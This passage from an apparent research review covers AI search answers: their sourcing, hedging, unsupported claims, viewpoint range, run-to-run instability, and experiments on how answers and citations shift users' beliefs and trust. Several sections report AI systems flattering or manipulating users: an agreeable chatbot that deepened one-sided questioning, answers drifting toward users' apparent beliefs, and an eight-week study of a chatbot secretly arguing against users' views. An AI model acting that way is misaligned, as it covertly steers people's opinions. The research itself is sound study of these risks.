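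The results for page length depend heavily on keeping only each page's best-matching passage. A long page has more passages and therefore more chances of a good match. If each passage had a 5 percent chance of seeming to support a claim by accident, a page with 2 passages would produce a false match about 10 percent of the time, and a page with 20 passages about 64 percent of the time. When Huang and colleagues averaged over all of a page's passages instead, on a smaller sample, most of the length effect vanished. The deficit for short pages shrank from 21.7 points to 1.1 for AI Overviews. It went from 14.8 points to a surplus of 1.8 for OpenAI's model, and from 14.5 points to a surplus of 0.7 for Perplexity. But averaging penalizes a long page for every passage about something else, so the true effect is probably somewhere in between.

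Huang and colleagues report this check only for length, but the same flaw could affect other rows in the table. Wikipedia articles tend to be long and forum posts short. Forums are also hard to download automatically, so Xu and colleagues excluded Reddit and similar platforms from their analysis. Khan Academy had the largest deficit, at 31.1 points, and its lessons are largely videos with little text to match. The results for Wikipedia and forums are plausible, but their size is uncertain.

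A low score also doesn't mean an answer treated a source unfairly. Most of the queries in this study were factual questions that people had typed into Google, and for those an encyclopedia is a better source than a forum. The lower scores for pages with a negative tone are harder to interpret. They could mean AI Overviews play down criticism and bad news, but a page about a war or a disease can have a negative tone without disagreeing with anyone.

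### Hedging and certainty

Huang and colleagues also report that search reduces hedging by up to 60 percent while preserving confident language. If so, AI search could make disputed claims look settled. They counted tentative words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", and certainty words, such as "always" and "never". The last row of the table shows the average length of an answer multiplied by its share of tentative words.

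| | GPT-4o-mini without search | GPT-4o-mini with search | AI Overviews | Perplexity with Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 87 | 140 | 83 | 190 |
| Tentative words | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Certainty words | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% | No figure |
| Approximate tentative words per answer | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 4.1 |

The 60 percent figure is the drop in tentative words from 2.5 to 1.0 percent. Certainty words fell by half in the same comparison, so the ratio of certainty words to tentative words rose from 0.39 to 0.49. AI Overviews also contained about half as many reasoning words in general, which suggests that much of the change comes from their clipped style.

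The effect is weaker still for the other systems. GPT-4o-mini used about two tentative words per answer with or without search, and the share of tentative words fell mainly because the answers with search were longer. In Perplexity's answers, the share was only 13 percent lower than in those of the model without search.

The choice of baseline is a bigger problem. Huang and colleagues compared the answers with those of a model without web access, for which hedging is often appropriate. If its recall of a court ruling's date is unreliable, it should write "probably 2019", but it can drop the "probably" once it has found the ruling. AI Overviews also run on a different company's model, so search is not the only difference between them and GPT-4o-mini.

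The concern about false confidence is that AI answers may state claims more firmly than their sources do. For example, a research review might conclude that phone bans "may slightly improve" grades, and an answer might say that they "improve" grades. To detect such changes, researchers would have to compare the hedging in each claim with the hedging in its source passage. Huang and colleagues argue that AI answers are more assertive than their sources warrant, but they do not report that comparison.

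### Claims that the cited pages do not support

Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 claims from 7,491 AI Overviews against the full text of the pages the Overviews cited. A language model sorted the claims into five groups.

| Result | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | The director Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Supported in broader terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m., a time that a source gave for 2025 |
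| Not mentioned in any cited page | 7.0% | A ticket seller for the Coachella festival that no cited page named |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, when a source described a flyby |
| Cited pages conflict with each other | 1.4% | The release year of a film |

The last three groups add up to 11.0 percent. Xu and colleagues call the most common failure "omitted", meaning that the cited pages, not the AI Overview, leave out the claim. Such a claim may well be true (the festival's tickets could have been on sale where the AI Overview said), but a reader who opened every link would find no evidence for it.

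Human reviewers agreed with the model on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts, including all 60 in the three failure groups. The typical AI Overview made about 12 claims, at most one of them unsupported. In about 42 percent of Overviews every claim was supported, and in 2.7 percent more than half of the claims were unsupported.

The 11.0 percent is probably too high. Xu and colleagues did not download pages from social media and video platforms, so a claim taken from a YouTube video counted as unsupported. If every doubtful claim in AI Overviews that cited such platforms were in fact supported there, the rate would fall to about 5.3 percent. Live information also distorted the results. For weather queries, Google takes temperatures from a data feed, and the cited forecast pages had changed by the time the researchers downloaded them. Only 48 percent of claims in the climate category, which consisted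 mostly of weather queries, counted as supported, compared with 95 percent for health and 94 percent for politics.

AI Overviews seem to do better on this measure than the chatbots Amani and colleagues studied, in whose answers at least 15 to 20 percent of claims had no support in any retrieved page, cited or not. The two teams studied different questions and kinds of answers, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Xu and colleagues also found that the credibility of the cited sites had little to do with how well the pages supported the claims, so an answer can misreport an excellent source. Aral and colleagues describe an AI answer from Google that attributed certain health risks to having an abortion, when the study it referred to had found those risks in women who decided against one.

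Omissions from AI Overviews are harder to count, because someone first has to decide what belongs in them. Medical advice is one of the easier cases. An audit of baby care and pregnancy queries, cited by Huang and colleagues, found that AI Overviews rarely included medical safeguards. For 33 percent of the queries, they were also inconsistent with featured snippets, the short extracts that Google shows prominently on the same results pages.

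### Reviews by journalists

Software can check whether a page supports a claim, but it is less reliable at judging whether an answer gives a fair account of the news. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC therefore asked journalists to judge answers for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). They worked at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries and rated the answers that ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions in 14 languages.

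AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of answers. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31 percent of answers, and 20 percent had major factual errors, including invented details and outdated information. Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, mainly because of its sourcing. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35 percent.

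The journalists applied a stricter standard than Xu and colleagues, because one problem was enough to mark down a whole answer. If every answer made 12 claims, and each claim independently had a 5 percent chance of a serious error, 46 percent of answers would contain at least one. The journalists also worked for organizations whose articles the assistants reuse, and the review did not compare the answers with ranked search results. The review is therefore better evidence that AI answers have problems than that they are worse than ordinary search.

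The assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study, although the EBU and BBC warn that the results from many broadcasters are not directly comparable with it. Their companion toolkit lists kinds of failure, including some that affect the viewpoints people encounter: an overconfident tone, refusals to answer legitimate news questions, and answers that shift with the wording of the question, sometimes toward what the user seems to believe.

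### The range of content in AI answers and ranked results

Three studies compared the range of content in AI answers with that of ordinary search, each using a different measure. Kirsten and colleagues used a language-model tool to identify the topics that came up for each query, then recorded which of them each system mentioned. Ranked results covered 78 percent of the topics on average, and the AI systems covered between 71 and 78 percent. The first five ranked results were usually enough for high coverage. For ranked results, the researchers counted only the titles, web addresses and snippets of the first ten links, so an AI answer covered about as many topics as a user would see by scanning the list without opening anything.

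For a typical query, an AI system and the ranked results shared only 60 to 68 percent of topics. Ranked results covered more topics when the query was ambiguous, such as "what is an example of inequality?". For the tenth of queries on which the systems agreed least, ranked results covered 67 percent of topics and AI Overviews 55 percent. Ranked results can include one link about income and another about mathematics, while an AI Overview tends to address only one interpretation.

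Aral and colleagues measured how much the texts varied in meaning with an embedding model, which compares texts by meaning as a dense search engine does. AI answers varied less than ranked results in every topic category. Ten web pages could score as more varied than one summary just because their authors write differently, so the researchers had a model paraphrase a quarter of the texts into a uniform style. They also repeated the analysis with a newer embedding model. AI answers still varied less.

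This can be consistent with the finding on topics. An answer on phone bans could mention grades, bullying and emergencies, as the ranked results do, but treat all three from one angle. The snippets might include a principal's praise, a parent's complaint and a researcher's doubts. But irrelevant results also raise the score on a measure of meaning. If one of the ten links was about phones on airplanes, the list would score as more varied without offering another view of phone bans.

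Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, counted distinct claims. They gave 27 language models 200 differently worded prompts on each of 155 topics, such as democracy or the Berlin Wall, and collected 1.7 million answers. Software split the answers into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. For comparison, the researchers did the same with the first 40 pages that Google returned for each topic. They measured diversity with a relative of the effective number:

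effective number of claims = exp(−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ))

where p₁ is the share of all claims that belong to the first group, and so on. This version gives rare items more weight than the formula with squared shares. With shares of 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10 percent, it gives 3.9, compared with 3.1 for the other formula.

Every model was less diverse than the web pages. GPT-5, the most diverse model, had an effective number of 2,621 claims per topic, while the pages had 3,110, or 18.7 percent more. Wright and colleagues estimated how completely each sample captured the claims available from its source, then cut the larger samples down to a common level. They consider the gap a lower bound because the sample of web pages was much less complete than the models' samples and so probably missed more of the rare claims. In most of the model families they tested, models became more diverse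 over three years, contrary to the predictions of a steady narrowing. Smaller models were more diverse than larger ones, possibly because larger models memorize more and so return to the same material.

Models that answered from memory averaged about 940 claims, and giving them passages from the first 20 search results added about 657. This is encouraging for AI search, although Wright and colleagues tested a retrieval system they had built themselves, not a commercial product. The benefit varied by country and was greatest for topics with diverse search results, such as those about the United States, the only country the researchers searched from. For five of eight other countries, the models' claims matched the English Wikipedia significantly better than the Wikipedia in the local language.

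These figures measure the range of claims a whole population could encounter. Few people would read 40 pages about the Berlin Wall or ask a chatbot about it in 200 ways, so the figures are weak evidence about what any one person learns. The count also includes claims regardless of accuracy, and some of the additional claims on the web are wrong.

### Answers that change between runs

AI answers also vary from one run to the next. Kirsten and colleagues selected questions that allow only a yes, no or mixed answer, and asked each AI system the same ones three times: at the start, after five minutes and after a day. Depending on the system and settings, the verdict changed in 9 to 28 percent of cases. Perplexity's Sonar was the least stable. When asked whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre, an AI Overview answered no, then yes five minutes later.

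In one round of tests, 17 percent of the verdicts in AI Overviews changed within five minutes. If the only verdicts are yes and no, and each run is independent, the twenty neighbors who ask the same question would together see both verdicts on somewhere between 34 and 86 percent of questions. The share would be 86 percent if all questions were equally unstable, with each run giving the less common verdict about 9 percent of the time. It would be 34 percent if the verdict were a coin toss on about a third of questions and never changed on the rest.

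People who argue that everyone gets the same answer assume less variety than this, but much of the variety is of little use. Whether Soria borders Navarre is a question of fact, so someone who receives the wrong answer has not gained a viewpoint. On a disputed question, chance variation could expose a group to both sides, but each person would see one verdict without learning that another run might have produced the opposite.

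Each user can see such disagreement directly in ranked results. Kirsten and colleagues labeled each of the first ten results for the same questions. All ten had the same label for only 16 percent of the questions. Of the AI answers, 55 percent were yes, 19 percent were no and 26 percent were mixed. Some of the disagreement in the ranked results probably comes from snippets that didn't address the question, since these may have counted as mixed.

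### Verdicts on disputed questions

Grossman and colleagues included 1,000 debate questions in their audit. Of the AI Overviews for these questions, 33.4 percent opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6 percent of Gemini's answers. The questions that received a yes or a no included whether armies should use robots, whether governments should restrict meat to limit global warming, and whether immigration laws need reform.

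Grossman and colleagues did not classify the text after the opening verdict, so the rest of an answer may still be balanced. But the first words matter most to people who read no further. The difference between two Google products also suggests that verdicts result from design choices that Google could change. Some of the questions have an answer that most people would accept. A yes to "Should LGBT rights be protected by law?", which was on the list, is less contentious than a yes on immigration law.

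Stray (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, proposes that an answer is neutral if people on opposing sides approve of it, and approve about equally. This test does not require researchers to list the positions on an issue. He collected 208,152 ratings of AI responses from 7,434 people, using politically charged questions from Reddit on 20 controversial American issues. On every issue, some responses won high approval from both sides, even though the sides strongly disagreed.

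This finding weakens the argument that one answer cannot serve a divided public. However, Stray studied answers from AI models in general, so the results don't show how often AI search products produce such answers. Raters may also approve of an incomplete answer. For example, an answer on phone bans could please both sides by leaving out the evidence against each side's position, and the raters might not notice the omission.

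### Parties and issues before elections

In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) counted which parties and issues came up in search results and chatbot answers in the week before two elections in 2024. They programmed web browsers to behave like users in five European countries before the European Parliament election, and in 15 American counties before the presidential election. The browsers sent neutral queries such as "who should I vote for" to Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo. The researchers put similar questions to Microsoft's Copilot, which could search the web, and ChatGPT, which could not. They collected 4,358 pages of search results and 205 chatbot answers.

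In Europe, all four search engines mentioned the radical right more than any other political family. Yahoo and DuckDuckGo mentioned it more than all the others combined. Since no one knows what share each party ought to have, Damião and colleagues compared the mentions with three benchmarks. On Google, the radical right's share of mentions was 30 percentage points above its share in the polls, 32 above its result in the previous election and 17 above its share of media coverage.

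The chatbots were more balanced, but not neutral. ChatGPT also mentioned the radical right more than polls or past election results would justify, though not more than the media did. Both chatbots mentioned Green parties more than most benchmarks predicted. Whether ChatGPT gave the radical right too much space thus depends on whether answers should reflect voters' support or news coverage. A third standard, equal space for every party, would favor small parties, much as false balance favors fringe ideas.

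In the United States, 83 percent of the issues in Google's results mattered more to Republican voters, and the share was 62 percent when the economy was excluded. Copilot's answers were fairly balanced and resembled Bing's results. ChatGPT mentioned the issues that matter most to Republicans almost twice as often as those that matter most to Democrats, but overall it matched the public's priorities better than Google did.

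The chatbots' better results in this comparison may have little to do with fairness. For search engines, Damião and colleagues counted only names in headlines and web addresses, which often mention no party. Only 7 percent of Bing's European results mentioned one. For chatbots, they counted names in the full text of the answer. They did not measure tone, so an article warning about a radical-right party counted the same as one praising it. Copilot was the only AI search system in the study, and it supplied only some of the 205 answers. Both chatbots also refused to answer some election questions, at rates that varied widely between countries.

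### Leaving out false claims

Measures of variety count every missing position as a loss, even when the position is a fabrication. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by the American radio network NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, using questions based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically.

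*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test of six chatbots and four search engines on 30 questions. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra monastery, though Russia had actually shelled it. For such a question, an answer that corrects the premise is more useful than a list that mixes Kremlin-aligned pages with accurate reports, even though the list has more diverse viewpoints.

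Thirty questions are too few to rank the products. Models may also catch well-known propaganda more easily than subtle false premises in news questions, which misled commercial models in the test by Suzgun and colleagues. Huo adds that the AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots.

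## Controlled experiments on what people ask and believe

An AI answer that corrects a false premise helps only the readers who believe the correction, and analyzing the text cannot show whether they do. To find out, researchers run controlled experiments in which they randomly assign people to different search tools or answers, then compare what the groups ask and believe. Random assignment should make the groups similar at the start, so a later difference probably comes from the tool or answer.

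AI search could change people's opinions through the questions they type, the slant of the answers, or the links that make claims seem more trustworthy. Each would need a different remedy. If people ask one-sided questions, a system could search more widely, but that would not help readers who trust a false claim because it has a link beside it.

### One-sided questions

People's search terms reflect what they already believe, even on an ordinary search engine. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, such as bitcoin, nuclear energy and the health effects of caffeine, and wrote Google search terms to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis judged which way each term leaned. Depending on the topic, 9 to 34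 percent of terms leaned one way or the other, and the lean tended to match the person's belief. The relationship was weak, though. The strongest correlation was 0.24, so beliefs accounted for at most about 6 percent of the variation in how the terms leaned.

The correlation rose to 0.34 when 713 people each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8 percent of them said they had worded the search to confirm their belief, so most of the slant seems unintentional.

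Psychologists call the preference for agreeable information selective exposure. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) was the first study to test whether AI search strengthens it. Each of 115 Americans was given one of three policy questions: whether the government should provide universal health care, whether it should fund "sanctuary cities", which limit their cooperation with federal immigration enforcement, and whether it should let people escape their student debt. Each participant used a mock search engine, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, or the same chatbot with links to its sources. For each topic, all three tools drew on the same 47 documents (18 in favor, 20 against and 9 neutral). Participants sent at least three queries, wrote a short essay and rated two new articles, one from each side.

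The main measure was the excess of confirmatory queries, meaning the share of a person's queries that sought support for their existing view minus the share that sought the opposite. Someone who sends three queries about the benefits of a policy they like and two about its drawbacks has an excess of 20 percent. The average excess was 1.5 percent with the search engine, 15 percent with the chatbot and 16 percent with the chatbot that showed links. Chatbot users sent about three and a half queries each, so there was roughly one extra confirmatory query for every two people, compared with one for every twenty or so on the search engine.

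Sharma and colleagues suggest that people voice more of their opinions to a chatbot because they treat it as a conversation partner. One participant complained about greedy colleges before asking the question. The mock search engine may also have contributed to the gap, since it matched words by sound and spelling while the chatbot searched by meaning, and a short phrase like "student loan forgiveness" leaves little room for an opinion. People now type much longer queries into Google's AI Mode, so the difference between a search box and a chatbot may partly be one of query length.

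Opinions on the policies hardly moved in any group, and the essays favored the writer's existing view to the same degree, about 35 percent, with all three tools. The balanced documents may have kept the chatbot's answers balanced even when the questions were slanted. But chatbot users were more partisan in judging the two new articles. On a 5-point scale, they agreed with the like-minded article 1.8 to 1.9 points more than with the opposing one, compared with 0.8 points among search engine users. Some of this gap could have existed from the start, because each group had about 40 people and participants rated the articles only once, after searching.

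People also favored material that agreed with them after they had asked their questions. Search engine users clicked an average of 4.5 links that supported their views and 3.3 that opposed them. Chatbot users had no list of links to choose from, but they spent 117 seconds reading answers that agreed with them and 79 seconds reading answers that did not. Part of the difference in reading time must come from the questions, since people who ask for one side get more of it to read.

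### Later comparisons of chatbots and search engines

No later experiment appears to have repeated this test on a disputed political question with a current product such as AI Mode. The closest follow-ups used a different subject or tool, or measured a different outcome, and their results only partly agree.

Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026), in *Learning by Chatting?*, asked 80 people to learn about nutrition over eight days with either ChatGPT or Google, and had the Google users switch off AI Overviews. ChatGPT users described a narrow opening question in 33 percent of their diary entries, compared with 4 percent for Google users. For instance, a ChatGPT user might give their height, weight and activity level and ask how much protein they need, rather than how much people need in general. Google users mentioned judging a source's credibility in 31 percent of entries, while ChatGPT users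 never mentioned it. Google users also checked information against another source more often, in 19 percent of entries compared with 3 percent.

ChatGPT's answers could leave out perspectives that users hadn't thought to ask for. One participant noted that it assumed everyone ate meat. On a test question comparing animal and plant protein, 3 of the 14 ChatGPT users who finished the study chose the right answer, compared with 12 of the 21 Google users. But 45 of the original 80 participants did not finish, more of them from the ChatGPT group, so the two groups of finishers may not be comparable. Their overall test scores did not differ significantly.

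*Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) also found that people who searched a catalog of live events by chatting explored less of it than others did. They made an average of 1.17 requests for things it did not contain, compared with 0.60 for people who used filters and 0.36 for people who used a hybrid of the two. A filter menu shows users what is available, but with an empty chat box they have to rely on what they expect to find. The hybrid's low figure suggests that visible options help even when people can also chat. Because a catalog of events has no opposing sides, this is evidence about how broadly people search, not about viewpoints.

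In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) found no difference between search engines and chatbots in their effects on people's arguments and opinions about disputed subjects. They assigned 194 people to a search engine or a chatbot based on OpenAI's gpt-5-mini and had them research one of four topics, including school uniforms and a ban on bottled water. Afterwards, search engine users listed an average of 2.58 arguments they had not mentioned before, and chatbot users listed 2.77. The two groups' explanations scored almost the same for reasoning. About two thirds of each group kept exactly the same opinion, and the shares who became more convinced or less convinced were also similar. Chatbot users took 479 seconds, compared with 329 for search engine users.

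Sharma and colleagues also found no difference in opinions or essays. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen did not measure the slant of people's questions. They designed their study to detect moderate differences, so it could have missed small ones. The topics were also old and familiar. They do not report that the chatbot searched the web, so the study is weaker evidence about AI search than about chatbots in general.

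### How the wording of a search changes beliefs

Leung and Urminsky tested whether slanted search terms affect people's beliefs. They told 1,658 people to type one of two opposing terms into Google, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", and then asked for their opinion. On all six topics, people's beliefs differed in the direction of the assigned term. In a separate check, 251 people saw identical results but thought they came from different terms, and their beliefs did not differ. So the content of the results changed people's beliefs, not the wording of the query.

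The researchers then showed 774 people ChatGPT-3.5's answers to the same kinds of opposing prompts. The table gives the gap between the two groups' beliefs in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers typically vary.

| Topic | Gap after Google results | Gap after ChatGPT answers |
|---|---|---|
| Future gas prices | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Future crime rates | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 1.39 | 0.50 |

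ChatGPT's answers mentioned the opposing view but still led the two groups to different beliefs. On nuclear energy, the gap was much smaller than after a Google search, which fits the argument that a summary can reduce the effect of a one-sided query. The comparison is rough because the Google and ChatGPT figures come from separate experiments, and OpenAI has since replaced the tested model many times.

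Few people would type "nuclear energy is bad" unprompted, so these experiments exaggerate the effect of ordinary searches. In a more realistic test of 751 people, one group searched Google about caffeine with their own terms and another with the balanced term "caffeine health benefits and risks". Each one-point difference in people's beliefs before the search corresponded to a difference of 0.64 points afterwards in the first group and 0.55 in the second. The slant of people's own terms accounted for only 0.045 of the 0.64 points, or about 7 percent. Most of the persistence in people's beliefs must therefore have had other causes, such as what they already knew about coffee.

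Even so, an extremely slanted search can affect what people do. Leung and Urminsky had 346 Dutch students search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, then offered them an energy drink to take home. Of those who read about benefits, 52 percent chose the caffeinated version, compared with 36 percent of those who read about risks.

AI search can weaken the link between a slanted question and its results, because the system writes its own queries. An early version of Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing turned "nuclear energy is good" into a search for the pros and cons of nuclear energy. It did not do this consistently, and in a test with 296 people, differently slanted queries about caffeine still led to different beliefs.

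### Answers that take a side

In April 2025, researchers tested the effect of an answer's slant separately from that of the question. They showed 2,004 US adults a mock search results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. All pages on a topic listed the same twelve results, of which four emphasized benefits, four emphasized harms and four were neutral. Some pages also had a 100-word AI summary, at the top or in the middle of the list, that covered only the benefits or only the harms. The summaries used only information already in the headlines and snippets.

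People's attitudes moved toward the view in the summary by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to take someone from the middle of the group that saw no summary to about its 60th percentile. Summaries at the top of the page moved attitudes more than those in the middle, but placement did not affect what people intended to do or which policies they supported. Only summaries about harms reliably changed intentions and policy support. For example, a warning about bacteria may put someone off raw milk, while a list of benefits may not persuade them to buy it.

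Summaries about benefits influenced people more if they knew little about the subject or trusted AI in general. The effect on people who knew little matters most for AI search, because people often search for things they know little about.

The effect would probably be smaller on a real results page for most questions, since the researchers told the model to leave out one side. But real AI Overviews sometimes favor one side too. A third of those that Grossman and colleagues collected for debate questions opened with a yes or a no. Other features of the experiment could have made the effect larger or smaller. Participants did not choose the topic, could not open any links and typically finished the study in under five minutes.

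Slant in conventional search has similar effects. In one of Epstein and Li's experiments, a biased ranking raised the share of people who took the side it favored from 50 to 63 percent. For comparison, a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation would move an evenly divided group to about 60 percent. *From SERPs to Sound* (2026) also cites research in which featured snippets changed people's attitudes on debated topics. A short AI summary may influence people about as much as a badly skewed list of links, though these experiments measured opinions differently.

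A conversation gives an opinionated system more chances to influence someone, because each answer can affect the next question. Sharma and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with chatbots that either agreed or disagreed with the participant. The chatbots searched only documents that were neutral or on their assigned side, and were instructed to favor that side. The paper's abstract gives 213 participants, but its detailed account gives 223, including the 75 who had used the neutral chatbots in the first experiment. The table adds the search engine users from the first experiment for comparison.

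| | Search engine | Neutral chatbot | Chatbot that agreed | Chatbot that disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess of confirmatory queries | 1.5% | 15.6% | 42.9% | 12.3% |
| Excess of essay sentences supporting the writer's existing view | 35.4% | 34.8% | 51.7% | 15.6% |
| Shift further toward the existing view (6-point scale) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Extra agreement with the like-minded article (5-point scale) | 0.80 | 1.84 | 2.44 | 1.51 |

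People who used the agreeable chatbot asked for support almost three times as heavily as those who used the neutral one. Their opinions also became slightly more extreme, though this effect only bordered on statistical significance. The disagreeing chatbot did not lead people to ask more balanced questions. It may have made their essays more balanced, but the difference from the neutral chatbot was also only borderline significant.

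Participants also rated the chatbots for bias. They noticed when a chatbot opposed their views, but rated the one that agreed with them as barely different from the neutral one. Complaints are therefore less likely to reveal a slant toward the user's views. A system that draws on someone's past conversations could develop such a slant without anyone intending it. Sharma and colleagues changed the documents and the instructions together, so it is unclear whether biased retrieval or biased writing had the larger effect.

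### Broadening the results

One possible remedy is to ask users to search more carefully, but Leung and Urminsky found that this had limited success. Having people search a second time did not weaken the link between their earlier and later beliefs, though only 130 people took part in that test. In another test, with 431 people, they asked some participants before the search to imagine how the opposite search term might have changed their beliefs. This roughly halved the gap between people who searched for the benefits of caffeine and those who searched for its risks, from 1.67 points to 0.87.

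Changing the results worked better. The researchers built a search engine that quietly replaced the results for a user's query with results for a balanced one, or mixed the two. They also built two chatbots on ChatGPT, one instructed to give the most relevant answer and the other to give several perspectives within the same 250-word limit. In the chatbot experiment, 793 people asked how age affects mental ability. Those who got several perspectives had a more positive view of aging afterward, averaging 3.98 points compared with 3.40 for the others, and rated the answers just as useful and relevant.

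The equal ratings are evidence against one of the main commercial objections to balanced answers, that users want a direct reply and would find other perspectives irrelevant. In a survey of 101 people, 84 percent also said they would be interested in a "Search Broadly" button, but interest in a hypothetical button is a poor guide to how often people would press it.

The evidence that broader results reduce polarization is less direct. The experiments on aging compared average beliefs, which can move even if people who started far apart remain far apart. The best test is the realistic caffeine search with 751 people, where the balanced term modestly weakened the influence of prior beliefs. People could also change their minds fairly easily on most of the topics. Leung and Urminsky warn that the benefit may shrink when people hold strong political views, and that broadening can spread misinformation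 when the omitted side consists of false claims.

### Links and trust

Readers rarely have time to check every claim in an AI answer, so they may treat links as a sign of quality. Li and Aral (2025) tested this in *Human Trust in AI Search* with 4,927 people representative of US adults. Participants read text from Google's AI Overviews on nine questions, including whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. Some versions had links to sources, and some of those links were broken, irrelevant or invented. Participants rated each answer for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness.

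Links made people trust the answers more, and invalid links raised trust as much as valid ones. The effect was stronger among people without a college degree and among Democrats. Links significantly raised trust in answers about inflation, jobs replaced by AI and civilian oversight of the police, but not in answers about gun control, immigration, taxes, health care, vaccines or climate change. Of the five questions that Li and Aral classed as policy debates, only the one on police oversight showed a significant effect. People may already have firm views on the other four, or the groups may have been too small to detect an effect on every topic. Either way, the experiment gives less reason to worry about links on the most divisive issues than the average result suggests.

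Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested a chatbot that answered questions live, with zero, one or five citations per answer, some of them random. Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but participants chose whether to check, so the skeptical ones may have checked more often.

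How a system displays its sources can also matter. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025), 394 Americans researched a disputed question with a chatbot that ran on Perplexity's sonar-pro model and searched the live web. The questions were about universal health care, human gene editing and rules against misinformation on social media. One group saw no sources, while the others saw them in an expandable list, in pop-up cards, at the foot of each answer, or in a sidebar next to the relevant text. When the sources were always visible, people moved the cursor over them about 25 times on average, but in every version the average number of clicks was below one. Most people never opened a source. Browsing records could show whether people behave the same way in everyday searches.

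Showing sources in a sidebar increased people's agreement with the proposal they were researching, compared with showing no sources. This was the only significant result among the eight effects on agreement that He and Liu estimated. With eight independent tests, there is about a one in three chance of at least one significant result by luck, so this finding needs a replication. The results on perceived knowledge were more consistent. People who saw sources at the foot of the answer or in the sidebar felt that they had learned less than people who saw none, unless the conversation contained many citations (roughly 25 or more, by the published estimates). A few links might make people notice how thin the support is, though people who feel less informed have not necessarily learned less.

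Li and Aral also showed some people identical text labeled as either an ordinary search result or the work of AI, and the AI label lowered trust on average. One of their statistical checks did not confirm this difference, so it is less certain than the effect of links. The difference also suggests that links partly offset the distrust caused by the AI label, which would be good when the answer is right and bad when it is wrong. Explaining how AI search works had no effect on average. Telling people that most other users had found an answer unhelpful lowered their trust, although the researchers had made up the percentages.

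### Speed and over-reliance

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people who compared products with an AI search tool finished in almost half the time of those who used a conventional search engine. They were about as accurate on routine tasks, but on a task that was difficult for the model, their accuracy dropped significantly and almost half of them made the wrong choice. Psychologists call this over-reliance, which means accepting a machine's output without enough checking.

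Whether AI saves time depends on the task. In the experiment by Yu and Karatoprak Ersen, chatbot users took longer than search engine users, perhaps because they had to read long replies. The question of whether students should wear uniforms has no single correct answer, so people cannot stop once they have found it. Saving time can also reduce understanding. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen cite experiments by Melumad and Yun with 10,462 people, in which those who used AI summaries developed shallower knowledge than those who used web searches and gave advice that other people were less likely to follow.

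Showing how confident the model is could reduce over-reliance. In the shopping experiments, people became significantly more accurate when colors in the answer showed the model's confidence, and they were much more likely to look for further information on claims marked as doubtful. But Li and Aral found that similar highlighting lowered trust, even when it marked some of the text as highly reliable, and led people to click less and spend less time on the answers. Their experiment did not test whether anyone made better decisions. The loss of trust could discourage companies from using the feature. The method also requires the model's confidence to be lower when it is likely to be wrong, and disputed questions have no wrong answer to mark.

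### How long the effects last

Sharma and colleagues, Leung and Urminsky, and the researchers who used mock pages about health all measured beliefs within minutes of a single search. Their experiments therefore can't show whether people forget a summary about raw milk by the next day or gradually come to believe similar summaries they read every week.

A much longer experiment on political persuasion gives some reason to doubt that repeated exposure adds up to a large change. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez and Nikolovski (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The secret arguments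 had little effect. Earlier experiments had found that AI could be very persuasive in a single conversation, but they mostly paid people to discuss a political topic, and people using a chatbot for their own purposes may rarely bring one up.

AI search could be more influential than the experimental chatbot because someone who types a question about an economic policy has already decided to read about it. But a search system that answers many kinds of questions would seldom push in one direction for eight weeks, as the chatbot did. To find out which is more influential, researchers would have to assign people to different versions of a real search product for months and keep asking for their opinions after the searches ended.

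## Field experiments and browsing records of what people click and read

Two published experiments have compared versions of a real search product for several weeks and tracked what people clicked and read. One changed Google for about a thousand Americans, and the other added AI answers to The Washington Post's search page. Their results appear to contradict each other, since AI answers cut visits to websites in the first and broadened people's reading in the second. Other researchers have studied records of ordinary browsing, which cover far more searches but make it harder to tell what caused a change. No published experiment seems to have tracked the opinions of AI search users for months.

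### Hiding AI Overviews from Google users

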